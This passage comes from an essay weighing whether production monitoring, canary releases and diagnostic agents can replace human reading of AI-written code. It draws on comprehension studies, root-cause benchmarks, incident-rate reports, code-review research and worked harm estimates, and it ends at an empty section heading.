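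Naur's evidence is two cases he knew at first or second hand. One was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since its design and relied almost entirely on the annotated code and their own knowledge. The groups that ran individual installations had full documentation but regularly got stuck on problems that these programmers solved easily.

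The other was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. A second team set out to extend it and had the full code and written design discussions. Several of their proposals were patches that ignored what the existing structure could already do. The original team noticed at once and suggested simpler solutions. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without the original team's help, the original structure was still visible, but the later additions had made it useless.

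Naur concludes that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running and producing useful results. He calls reviving it from documentation alone "strictly impossible", but elsewhere describes revival as costly and likely to produce a theory that differs from the original. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because two cases can't show that documentation is never enough. He argues more generally that recognising how a new demand resembles something the program already does takes judgement that no set of rules can capture. That doesn't show that language models can't make this judgement, since they don't work from a written set of rules either.

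Suppose an agent wrote the cache in March, and in June the engineer asks the same model why it stores prices by the gram. The model doesn't remember writing the code, so it reads it as a stranger would, only much faster, and gives a reason. That reason may sound plausible even if nobody ever considered the choice. Sigelman similarly complains in RunLLM's article that an engineer investigating an incident can't question the model about the reasoning behind its design. By Naur's definition, the cache was dead when it merged unless someone on the team had kept up with it. Saved records of the agent's session would help, because they contain the task and the reasons the model gave at the time, but they can't contain a consideration that never came up, such as a change of tariff.

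Naur's remedy for a dead program was to discard it and have a new team solve the problem from scratch. Agents have made this much cheaper, and Sigelman expects companies to run several differently written versions of the same program side by side within two years. But if agents rewrote the shop's cache from the same task description, the new version might well keep prices forever too.

Some of the theory can survive without anyone reading the code. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* proposes that engineers can own a system they mostly did not write if they know what it does in use, monitor it, deal with its failures and keep improving its design. In IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, Spiros Xanthos, head of the AI company Resolve AI, similarly says that most of the context an AI system needs is in the live system, not the code, and that experienced developers build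 up an intuition for it over years. A shop manager who knows how carriers charge could have chosen the right repair without reading any code, though she could not have found the mechanism behind the fault.

### What people understand of code they did not write

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academics and professional developers on three small Java tasks. Each participant wrote a program for one task unaided and for another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. Afterwards, they unexpectedly had to find faults that the researchers had planted in their own two programs and in a ready-made solution to the third task.

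| Code | Faults found | Time per fault, adjusted for skill and task | Markings that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written unaided | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 41.6 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | 12.7% |

Unread code belongs in the last row, because the person looking for the fault took no part in writing it. In that row, participants took 2.7 times as long per fault as in their own code, and they missed a third of the faults. The conditions were easy, since participants had a single short piece of code with its description and knew the code contained faults.

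The chatbot still saved time overall. Participants finished programming about ten minutes sooner with it and then spent only half a minute longer looking for faults. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self". The overall time saving may not hold for larger programs, where finding a fault takes hours.

Other experiments point mostly the same way. In one by Balepur and colleagues, cited by Oertel and colleagues, 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 52 developers learned an unfamiliar library, and those with AI help did worse on a later quiz. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference among 21 participants. Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*,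 gave students GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for work on an existing program. Their performance improved but their understanding did not, though with only 15 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate gain. Students who understood more went back to look at code after writing it 4.7 times as often as the others.

An engineer can also ask a model to explain code she has never seen. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), readers with AI help scored 3.22 out of 4 on a quiz about the code, and readers without it scored 3.23. Both scores were high, which left little room for improvement. The readers with AI help also reacted more slowly, which suggests that the help increased their mental load. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) reports better results for Ivie, a tool that places short explanations next to newly generated code. Programmers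 using Ivie answered 90.2 percent of questions correctly, compared with 65.0 percent for those using an ordinary chatbot, so the way a tool presents an explanation matters a good deal. The researchers could grade these quizzes because they knew the right answers, but during an outage nobody may be able to tell whether an explanation is correct.

### Agents that look for the cause

Vendors and researchers propose having agents diagnose the fault as well. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 90 failures from eight public collections. In each case, the agent was given telemetry from before and during the failure and had to name the faulty component.

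In one case, an online shop's cart service can't reach the inventory service because the inventory service's network address no longer leads to any running copy of it. The cart service reports hundreds of errors, while the inventory service reports none because it receives no requests.

An agent that could write its own database queries correctly identified the inventory service as the source of the fault. It first found that calls to the cart were failing, then saw in the logs that the inventory service's address was refusing the cart's connections, and finally confirmed that requests to inventory had dropped from about 1,450 a minute to none. Two agents whose developers had fixed parts of the procedure in advance blamed the cart instead. One never read the logs, and the other looked only at calls that services had received, so it could not detect that inventory had stopped receiving them.

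The better agents are fast. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, using database queries, named the right component in 85.6 percent of cases and took 45 seconds per case. But the test requires only the component's name, so "inventory" is a complete answer to the cart problem. An engineer would still have to discover that the address leads nowhere and decide how to repair it, so the score measures something close to the second of the four steps.

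Other tests are stricter. *ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM, 2026) uses 59 incidents on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. An agent that misses any cause scores zero, and one that names the right cause along with a wrong one scores half. In one task the right answer is the network rule that blocks traffic to the shop's front end, which is closer to a mechanism than the front end alone. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* lists the current scores. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also test whether the agent can trace how the fault spread. The original OpenRCA gave agents 68 gigabytes of telemetry, according to *Beyond Microservices* (2026).

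| Test | What the agent must name | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRCA, 335 failures | The cause | About 11%, best model in the original results | *Beyond Microservices* |
| OpenRCA 2.0, 500 failures | The exact set of causes | 20.7%, average of 11 models | Fang and colleagues |
| ITBench-AA, 59 incidents | Every cause, with deductions for wrong ones | 56.2%, best model in November 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
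| RCAtlas, 90 failures | One faulty component | 88.9%, best run | Bi and colleagues |
| RCABench, 500 failures | One faulty service | 90.0%, best combination of model and agent | Lu and colleagues |

The scores depend heavily on what counts as a right answer, so the table can't show how fast agents have improved. The best ITBench-AA score did rise from 47 percent in May 2026.

An agent can name the right service without understanding the failure. In OpenRCA 2.0, agents named at least one correct service in 76.0 percent of cases, but connected it to the symptom through a verified chain of causes in only 61.5 percent. About one in five of the correct answers therefore lacked a sound explanation, which makes them a poor basis for a repair.

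Lu and colleagues went through 154 failed diagnoses by hand. In 30 to 44 percent of them, depending on the model, the agent treated silence as a sign of health, the same error as passing CrowdStrike's crashed machines because they reported no problems. In about as many, it blamed the service with the most prominent errors, although the fault had started elsewhere. Adding checks aimed at such mistakes raised accuracy by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points, so at least some of these errors are avoidable. However, *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) cites a study of five models in which the most common failures persisted in stronger models and better prompts alone did not fix them.

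Live incidents are harder than benchmark cases in several ways. In RCAtlas and ITBench-AA, the agents work on recorded data, so they can't make the outage worse or try a repair. Most of the faults were injected on purpose. Bi and colleagues tell the agent when the failure happened, and they excluded cases with several faults at once, with trouble already under way, or with no evidence of the fault in the telemetry. Of the 542 cases they examined, 348 passed these rules. The rules make the test fair, but they would exclude the shop's outdated prices, which leave no sign in ordinary telemetry. *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*, from Traversal, a company with its own interest in the subject, also warns against treating benchmark scores as evidence that an agent is ready for production.

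### An agent that follows the change

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, offers a preview of a product that combines these steps. In *Ship code safely at AI speed with Bits Release*, Shiban and Turbat describe how the product reads a pull request, works out what the change should achieve, lists checks, and runs them as the change moves towards production.

In one hypothetical example, a furniture shop adds a chat assistant. After the release, an agent called Bits Release tries the assistant as a customer would and gets empty recommendations, although there are no errors and response times look normal. A companion agent, Bits Code, finds that the shop's front end had permission to call the product catalogue in the test environment but lacks it in production, and opens a pull request with a fix. Once the fix is live, Bits Release runs the checks again, and it can turn some of them into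 permanent monitors.

Shiban and Turbat give no figures for how often the diagnoses or fixes are right, and they don't say whether a person has to approve a fix. If the product works as they describe, it addresses a weakness of standard health checks by testing whether a feature does its job. But it bases the checks on the pull request, so for the shop's cache it would probably confirm that checkout is faster and miss the outdated prices, just as alerts written by the cache's author would.

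Passing a check doesn't prove that a fix is safe. In their example, permission to call every service in the company would restore the recommendations just as well as permission to call the catalogue, but it would also create a security hole that none of the checks they describe is designed to find.

### When no person can check the explanation

Sigelman wants an automated loop in which signals from production continuously feed into the next version of the code. Agents would complete the investigation, and the engineer on duty would then make a decision. If nobody knows the code, she can't judge the agents' explanation by reading it, so her approval adds little.

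The loop helps mainly by speeding up diagnosis. In November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers took about two hours to find the file that had brought down the network. If an agent had found it in 15 minutes, which is 20 times GPT-6.1 Sol's average on prepared cases, it would have saved Cloudflare's customers most of that time. Agents can't shorten the rollout of a repair in the same way, because the repair is a new change that needs its own canary and bake time.

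Suppose such a loop handles the shop's memory problem. The agent correctly finds that nothing deletes old prices, and it limits the cache to 100,000 prices. Memory use stays level, the canary passes, and the alert clears. But every crash had also emptied the cache, so no price had ever been more than about nine days old. Now the servers run for months, and the limit never deletes the most-used prices. When the carrier raises its tariff, the shop keeps using the old prices and undercharges on many of its orders. The records show a successful fix, so the next agent has no reason to look again.

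*DataTrace* (2026) cites AgentLens, a study of coding tasks in which agents reached a correct patch through chaotic or unverified steps in 0.5 to 23.2 percent of the runs that passed their tests, depending on the model. Such a patch may still be a good one, and these were not repairs to live systems. Over time, though, repairs made without understanding the program could degrade it as ten years of additions degraded Naur's compiler, and agents can add them far more quickly.

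People who can't read the code can still test part of an explanation. If stored prices are filling the memory, memory use should stay level on a server with the cache switched off. If the agent's repair stopped the growth, undoing it on one server should bring the growth back. These tests would reveal an invented cause, but they would not show that the limit of 100,000 prices is a bad repair, because the explanation behind it is true. To reject that repair, somebody has to ask how long a delivery price stays valid, and neither the code nor its telemetry contains the answer.

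## What happens to incident rates when more code ships unread

The faults described so far show what the safeguards can miss, but not how often unread code causes trouble. Several companies and research groups have measured how live systems are affected as AI writes more of the code. Most compare teams or periods by how much they use AI. AI use is only a rough guide to how much code goes unread, because people read some AI-written changes closely and approve some human-written ones at a glance.

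### How much code people still review

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Throughout the period, about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI use received a formal review from someone other than the author. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use. The true gap could be larger, because some of the pull requests without traces must contain AI-written code.

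Review fell much further at an anonymous business software firm. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm supplied its records but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the firm labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-authored.

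The firm's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a human-written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share approved without a comment stayed at about half. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19 to 84 percent. If 89 percent of pull requests still received human review in early 2025, the number that received none grew about ninefold.

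These records still don't show how much code went unread, since a developer may have read what the agent wrote before submitting it.

### Google's survey and Faros' telemetry

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 edition, and 90 percent of them used AI at work, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. The main result, according to Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025*, is that teams that use AI more deliver more, but their delivery is less stable, with more failed changes and more rework. Google sells AI coding tools, so it has little reason to exaggerate the instability. But a company under pressure to ship quickly might both adopt AI and break things more often, and a survey of this kind can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of that pressure.

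Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) analyses two years of records, rather than opinions, from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros sells a platform for measuring engineering work and managing spending on AI. For each team, the report compares the two quarters of lowest AI use with the two of highest.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
| --- | --- |
| Pull requests merged without review by a person or an agent | +31.3% |
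| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

Faros reports a 31.3 percent rise in the share of pull requests merged without review but doesn't give the starting share. If it was 10 percent, the rise would bring it to about 13 percent. The 31.3 percent figure also excludes pull requests that only an agent reviewed, so it understates the growth in changes that no colleague looked at.

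The last two rows are hard to reconcile. If incidents per pull request rose to 3.43 times their old level and monthly incidents to only 1.58 times, the teams must have merged fewer than half as many pull requests as before. But each developer was merging more. The figures may come from different sets of teams, since Faros requires data from only six companies for each measure. A few teams can also inflate the average, since a team that goes from one incident per thousand pull requests to ten counts as a 900 percent rise.

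If a team's size stayed constant, 57.9 percent more incidents and 16.2 percent more pull requests would mean 36 percent more incidents per pull request, about a seventh of the headline increase of 242.7 percent. If risk grows in proportion to the size of a change, larger pull requests would account for all of that 36 percent, and adjusting for size would reduce the headline increase to about 127 percent. Faros says it plans to examine the effect of size in a later edition.

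Faros' report describes the headline figure as a tripling of the probability that a pull request causes an incident. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* page corrects this to "a ratio, not a probability", because one pull request can be linked to several incidents and not every incident traces back to a recent merge. Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026) also notes that the ratio doesn't attribute incidents to particular changes, and adds that newer research finds some of the early problems easing and other bottlenecks getting worse. The figures here come from Faros' spring edition, and it has since published one for the third quarter of 2026.

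About a tenth of the teams also recorded how often they deployed, and their deployments fell by about 11 percent. If those teams merged more code, as teams in the full sample did, each deployment contained roughly 30 percent more changes. Some of the extra incidents could therefore have come from larger deployments rather than worse code.

According to Faros's summary, DORA concluded that strong engineering practices offer some protection against AI's downsides, but Faros found the same deterioration at companies with strong practices. Agents opened fewer than 1 percent of the pull requests in Faros's data on their own initiative, so neither source offers much evidence about teams that have deliberately stopped reading code.

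### What engineering leaders report

Vendors have also surveyed managers and engineers. New Relic, which published *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026), sells monitoring software. Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned a survey that Stokel-Walker (2026) describes in *AI code causes real world production outages*. LaunchDarkly, which sells feature flags, summarises its survey in *AI-generated code ships fast, but runtime control hasn’t kept up* (2026). Qodo sells code review, and Lightrun, which published *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026), sells tools for debugging live systems.

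| Source | Who answered | What they reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Relic | 200 US technology managers and executives | 94% rate AI code above human code at review; 78% have had more production incidents over 12 months; 82% had a production problem from AI code within six months |
| Stokel-Walker, on Undo | 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies | 81% had an incident linked to AI coding tools within six months; 35% of AI code goes live before the team fully understands it |
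| LaunchDarkly | Engineering leaders and developers | 69% of teams roll back or urgently patch something at least weekly |
| Qodo | 500 US engineers and engineering leaders | 89% have had at least one AI-related production incident |
| Lightrun | 200 leaders in operations and reliability | 43% of AI code needs manual debugging in production after passing its tests |

The 78 percent is the share of respondents who told New Relic that their production incidents had increased. The question did not ask whether AI-written code had caused the incidents, and a company that shipped twice as much could have more of them even if each change was safer than before. New Relic's page for the report shortens the finding to "78% more incidents", which would mean that the number of incidents rose by 78 percent, a different and much more useful result.

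The report also links to a study by CodeRabbit, a code review company, for its claim that AI-generated code introduces about 1.7 times more critical runtime issues. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that CodeRabbit examined 470 open-source pull requests and found an average of 10.83 issues in the AI-generated ones and 6.45 in the human ones. That ratio is 1.7, so the claim seems to rest on issues found by examining the code, not on failures in live systems. Help Net Security then credited the figure to New Relic's own study.

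In the surveys, between 81 and 89 percent of companies had at least one AI-related incident. The figures would be roughly this high even if AI-written code caused no more failures than human-written code. In New Relic's survey, AI wrote more than half of the code at most companies. Suppose it writes 60 percent and is exactly as reliable as people. If a company has two incidents, each caused by one change, the chance that AI wrote at least one of the faulty changes is 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent. With four incidents, it is 97 percent. The surveys have no control group of similar companies without AI.

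LaunchDarkly's figure has a different weakness, because weekly rollbacks can also be a sign that checks are working, as Stripe's record suggests. Respondents' judgement of the risk is vague too, because the 91 percent who consider AI code "equally or more likely" to cause production issues include those who see no difference.

In New Relic's survey of 200 leaders, 62 percent said their teams often or always trust AI-generated code enough to ship it without checking every line. New Relic's report suggests that this trust may explain the incidents. The company asked the same people about both, so it could roughly compare teams that check every line with teams that don't, but the published results don't include that comparison.

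### Why reverts can stay flat while incidents rise

He and colleagues instead measured reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones in the shared main copy of the code. The share of the firm's pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, whereas one might expect it to grow if unreviewed changes were much worse than reviewed ones. Developers were opening about 1.4 times as many reverts each, but 1.8 times as many pull requests overall.

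A fairly large difference in quality could still have gone unnoticed. Suppose developers later revert 2 percent of the changes that a colleague has reviewed and 4 percent of the rest. When review coverage falls from 89 to 68 percent, the overall rate rises only from 2.2 to 2.6 percent, and a small improvement in the agents' code could cancel out that increase. The measure also counts pull requests that undo earlier changes but doesn't show whether a person had reviewed those changes.

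Reverts and incidents also don't always rise and fall together, because many faults cause one without the other. The online shop's delivery-price cache could have several such faults.

| What happens | Revert? | Incident? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers run out of memory, and an engineer undoes the change in the main copy | Yes | Yes |
| Servers run out of memory, and an engineer turns the flag off and later merges a repair | No | Yes |
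| The canary fails, and the pipeline restores the old version before customers notice | Only if someone also removes the code | No |
| A colleague dislikes the design and undoes it before deployment | Yes | No |
| The shop charges outdated prices, and nobody notices | No | No |

If teams increasingly fix forward because agents make repairs quick to write, reverts will fall even if faults become more common. At the firm He and colleagues studied, bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, while those for new features rose 2.1-fold. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI-written code or old faults that developers finally had time for. Within 7 or 14 days of an AI-authored change, a developer was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository, but that test would miss a defect that surfaces after three months.

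He and colleagues therefore claim only evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and say that reverts and follow-up fixes don't capture defects, incidents or maintainability. Their flat revert rate is compatible with the rise in incidents that Faros reports, but it does count against the idea that quality collapses as soon as people stop reviewing a third of the changes. In another favourable case, the investor Tunguz writes on his blog that Replit, which makes a coding agent, tripled its output per engineer while reversions and incidents stayed flat. Tunguz doesn't say whether he means the total or the rate per change. A flat number of incidents with several times as many changes would be a large improvement, while a flat rate per change would mean several times as many incidents.

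### Amazon, March 2026

Amazon's case shows how hard it can be to agree on what AI caused, even within one company. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarizes a March 2026 Financial Times report on an internal email and a briefing about outages in Amazon's online shop. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote that the site's availability had "not been good recently". The briefing described a trend of incidents with a "high blast radius", linked them to "Gen-AI assisted changes", and cited new uses of AI for which safeguards were not yet fully established.

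Amazon disputes the link. Its spokesperson Maxine Tagay told IT Brew that only one of the outages was related to AI, that none involved AI-generated code, and that Amazon's cloud business was not involved. According to Woodruff, Amazon also issued a correction to the newspaper's account.

The two versions are partly compatible, because a change can be AI-assisted without containing AI-written code. For example, an engineer might ask an AI tool how to change a setting and then type the command herself. But the versions still differ on whether there was a trend or a single incident, and outsiders can't tell which is right without the incident reviews.

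The Decoder also reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon already required code reviews, so the reported change is a separate approval for AI-assisted work. Tagay doesn't mention such a rule in his reply as reported by IT Brew.

Amazon requires reviews, so the outages are poor evidence about code that nobody opened, though they could involve code that someone approved after a glance. One anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people rely on AI so much that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether", but one engineer's account can't establish how common that is.

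### A study that would settle it

None of these sources tracks individual read and unread changes through the same rollout to see which ones later fail. Woodruff argues that unread code is dangerous but concedes that he can't name an outage caused by AI-written code. The study by He et al. comes closest to making the comparison because it identifies which pull requests a person reviewed, but it has no incident records to match with them.

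Matching the two would be an easy first step. Simply comparing read and unread code would mislead, however, because reviewers spend more time on changes that look dangerous, so the code they read could fail more often than the code they skip. Late in the study, the firm began approving some pull requests automatically. If its rule had a cut-off, say 50 lines, researchers could compare changes just below it with changes just above it, which should otherwise be similar.

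A randomised trial would be more convincing. The firm already merges about a third of its pull requests without human review, so it could run one without removing any existing reviews. It could pick half of those unreviewed changes at random and have a person read each one until they can explain it to a colleague. Both halves would go through the same tests, canary and bake time. For at least six months, engineers who don't know which changes were read would trace each incident to the change that introduced the fault. They would also need to look for silent faults, for example by comparing prices with invoices, and record how long each diagnosis took. A faulty change that a reader stops would still count among the changes that were read, since stopping it is part of what reading achieves.

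Suppose one unread change in 500 causes an incident and reading halves that rate. The trial would then need about 23,500 changes in each group, by the formula for canary analysis. The firm averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month, so enrolment would take nearly seven months even if all were eligible. Reading one group's changes at 15 minutes each would take one person more than three years of full-time work. If reading prevented only a fifth of the incidents, each group would need about 176,000 changes.

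Randomising single changes would also understate the value of reading, because someone who reads one change to a cache is better prepared to review the next one and to respond when the cache fails. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to assign whole services to have all their changes read or left unread for a year or more. The trial would need many services, probably from several companies.

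## Whether finding errors in production can replace understanding the code

No published trial has compared code changes that someone read with changes that no one read, so the dispute over whether people should keep reading code rests on arguments and older studies of code review.

### The case for relying on production

Charity Majors, the best-known advocate of testing on live systems, co-founded Honeycomb, which sells telemetry software. In Increment's *I test in prod* (2019), she describes an operating system upgrade on all of Honeycomb's servers. Engineers tested the upgrade and tried it on less important servers first, but in production it conflicted with jobs that run on the hour. The tests had missed the conflict because they covered only 50 of the 60 minutes in an hour.

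Majors argues that every deployment is a unique combination of code version, machines, users and moment in time, so testing the code anywhere else leaves that combination untested. She also believes that 20 percent of the effort catches 80 percent of the bugs, so engineers should put less effort into perfecting code before deployment and more into watching it run.

*AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, from charity.wtf, adds that engineers' mental model of a system always differs greatly from the system its users meet. It borrows a test from the programmer Chad Fowler, which is to imagine deleting the entire program. A team that could not safely rebuild it doesn't know which behaviour its users depend on, even though it had the code. Woodruff, who opposes shipping unread code, agrees that large systems have become too big for any one engineer to understand. He writes that the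 people behind Microsoft's November 2026 outage made sensible decisions within such a system.

There is a strong argument that an hour spent on canaries and telemetry prevents more harm than an hour spent reading code, if nobody understands a large system, reviewers miss many of its faults, and only live use exposes it to everything that can go wrong.

Advocates of finding errors in production do not propose that engineers stop reading code. Majors used her boldest wording in the abstract of a 2019 talk, O'Reilly's *Engineer for the future of Cloud*, where she called time spent on non-production systems "wasted time", but she was complaining about test environments. She wants tests both before and after deployment, and in 2026 she denied having told anyone to drop code review. Willison quotes her warning that teams which ship code faster than engineers can read it are drawing on a "trust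 account" that took years to build. Sigelman told RunLLM that nobody can judge software without its live workload, but he also called the growth in unreviewed code a "full-on crisis" and expects testing before deployment to become stricter. Joshua Klein makes a similar case in *With AI, The Proof Is in Production* (2026), published by Harness, which sells feature flags. He advises teams to keep reviewing and testing, though he thinks neither proves anything by itself. StrongDM goes further than any of them, with a rule against human review.

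The first premise is also weaker than it looks, because someone who can't explain all of an online shop's software can still explain one change to it and see that a cache never deletes a price.

### What code reviewers find

Programmers expect code review to find more faults than it does. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied code review at Microsoft in *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*. Of the 873 programmers they surveyed, 44 percent gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. But only 14 percent of the 570 review comments they sorted concerned defects, while 29 percent suggested improvements such as clearer code. Five comments concerned security, and most of the defects were simple logic errors, such as a case the programmer had forgotten.

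In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) studied what people changed in the code during review, because reviewers' comments don't always lead to changes. They classified more than 1,400 changes in two projects. About three-quarters affected maintainability, which is how easily programmers can read and modify the code, and a quarter affected what the program did. Of more than 30 projects that claimed to review all their code, only two did.

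Code review also has little measurable effect on later defect counts. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) could not reproduce an earlier finding that participation in review influenced how many defects appeared after release. Measures of review barely improved a statistical model of those defects, whereas a module's size, earlier defects and number of authors predicted them well. However, a record of who took part in a review doesn't show how closely they read the code. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites studies in which 64.7 percent of pull requests received no comments.

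Closer reading finds faults that other checks miss. *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (2022) describes engineers who went back over about 2.5 million lines that had already passed a company's quality checks. In seven rounds they found 193 logic faults, about one for every 13,000 lines, and many smaller problems, such as violations of coding standards. The figures don't show how many of these a canary would also have caught.

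In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 82 percent of programmers said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, typically deeper and more likely to expose subtle defects. So if hurried reviewers who don't know the code do poorly, that is weak evidence against the value of understanding it. A team that stops reading its code also stops training the reviewers who would find subtle defects.

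It is unclear whether people find different things in agents' code. In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann (2026) had a language model sort 19,007 review comments on agents' pull requests. The model put 38.5 percent in a category for logic and features, but that category includes suggestions about how to build a feature, so the figure isn't comparable with the 14 percent at Microsoft. Many of the comments may also not be from people, since agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments on other agents' pull requests in the projects compared in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026).

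If review mainly improves maintainability, a canary can replace only part of it, because users don't notice badly organised code that works. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) tested AI coding tools on tasks with hidden checks of both behaviour and structure. In 13.3 percent of 483 results, the program behaved correctly but broke the structural rule. An agent might, for example, copy the shop's price calculation into four places instead of reusing one. Customers would see correct prices until someone updated only three of the copies. An agent can miss the fourth copy too, so the risk remains even if, as advocates of unread code can reply, agents rather than people maintain the code.

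Reviewers also decide whether a change should exist at all. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) quotes the engineer David Poll as saying that "the system can work perfectly and still be the wrong thing to have built". Fowler agrees about the purpose of review, but expects telemetry to matter more as people read less code, since it shows what users are trying to do, including things they never mentioned in interviews. The shop's manager could also decide, without reading any code, whether a feature belongs in the shop, provided the agent built what it said it built.

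### Inputs that have not yet occurred

The main objection to relying on production is that live use tests only the inputs that occur. As the outages at Google and Microsoft showed, a clean record is weak evidence about conditions that did not arise during that period. Someone who reads the code can sometimes rule out a fault for every possible input. Suppose a function rejects any list with fewer than 21 values, then reads the twenty-first value on the next line. Anyone who understands those two lines knows that no list can make the program read past the end. A billion successful requests would not establish that if all of them contained long enough lists.

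Readers don't always use this advantage. Google's reviewers presumably missed the lack of error handling in Service Control, and the staged rollout didn't reveal it either. A fuzzer can supply unusual inputs, but it needs a way to recognise a wrong result. It can easily detect a crash, but it can't detect an outdated delivery price unless someone has specified how long prices remain valid.

Another objection is that some harm can't be reversed. The usual reply is to apply stricter rules to changes that can cause such harm, and Majors herself observes that companies tolerate the least risk near stored user and billing data. This is sensible, but it means that finding errors in production can't always replace understanding the code, and that someone has to recognise which changes are dangerous before they go live.

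### Users as unwitting testers

*Owning Code in the Age of AI* objects that if teams simply "ship fast and observe", users bear the consequences of the teams' speed. The shop's canary customers don't know they are in a test and haven't agreed to it.

However, users of reviewed software also encounter faults, and nobody asked for their consent either. Woodruff accepts that people wrote and reviewed the software behind the November 2026 outages in the traditional way. Much ordinary software isn't even reviewed. In the projects studied in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), teams merged on average 30.5 percent of human-written pull requests with no human review, compared with 34.5 percent of those written by agents. A canary at least exposes fewer people to a fault than releasing to everyone at once.

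This reply is convincing about the amount of harm but less convincing about who bears it. If the shop stops reading code to save its engineers' time, the shop benefits while its customers take on the extra risk. The shop could share that benefit by compensating anyone a canary release harms, or it could ask for volunteers, as Azure does for its canary regions. But volunteers may not be typical customers, and they can't consent for other people whose data the program handles.

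*Owning Code in the Age of AI* proposes recording how people use a system and replaying it in an isolated environment, so that failures hurt nobody. Meta's shadow traffic already works much like this. Replay would let the shop find many faults before exposing customers to them. However, it covers only what customers have done before, and the recordings would include personal data that the shop has to protect.

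### How many people each method protects

The amount of harm can be estimated. Suppose a change has a 5 percent chance of being faulty and the service has a million users. A canary exposes 1 percent of them, and if the change is faulty, there is a 90 percent chance that the canary reveals it. A revealed fault harms the 10,000 canary users, and a missed fault eventually harms everyone:

expected users harmed = 0.05 × (0.9 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000) = 5,450

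The faults that the canary reveals contribute only 450 to this total. The other 5,000 come from the faults it misses.

| Safeguards | Expected users harmed per change |
| --- | --- |
| None | 50,000 |
| Reading that removes half the faults, no canary | 25,000 |
| The canary above, no reading | 5,450 |
| A canary ten times smaller | 5,045 |
| A canary that reveals 95% of faults | 2,975 |
| The canary above, plus reading that independently removes half the faults | 2,725 |

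In this example a canary does far more good than reading the code, which supports the advocates. Improving the health checks helps much more than shrinking the canary, which does nothing about missed faults. A smaller canary also gets less traffic, and if that lowered its chance of revealing a fault from 90 to about 89 percent, the whole gain from shrinking it would disappear.

Adding reading to the canary halves the harm only if the two methods work independently. In a thousand changes, 50 are faulty, and the canary reveals 45 of those. Suppose reading removes 25 faults, all of which the canary would have revealed anyway. The five serious faults that the canary misses remain, and the expected number of users harmed per change falls only from 5,450 to 5,200. If reading instead removes those five and 20 others, the number falls to 250.

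The value of reading code depends less on how many faults it finds than on which ones. A crash that affects every checkout would probably show up in the canary, so a reader who spots it first spares only the canary users. A reader who notices that stored prices never expire could protect all the customers. The defects that Microsoft's reviewers found were often forgotten special cases, which a small canary can easily miss. This suggests that reading and canary releases miss faults somewhat independently, but it doesn't show how independently.

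Checks can also overlap when a person relies on an agent's review. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, one engineer had an agent review agents' work and then checked its findings. According to the study, such an engineer may miss the same problems as the agent, because they check only what it found. The same engineer also caught a test that had passed the automated checks but failed in three of five runs on their own computer. At that rate, a single run would pass two times in five, so rerunning a test can be a useful check that doesn't depend on an agent's opinion.

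### When production is a good enough test

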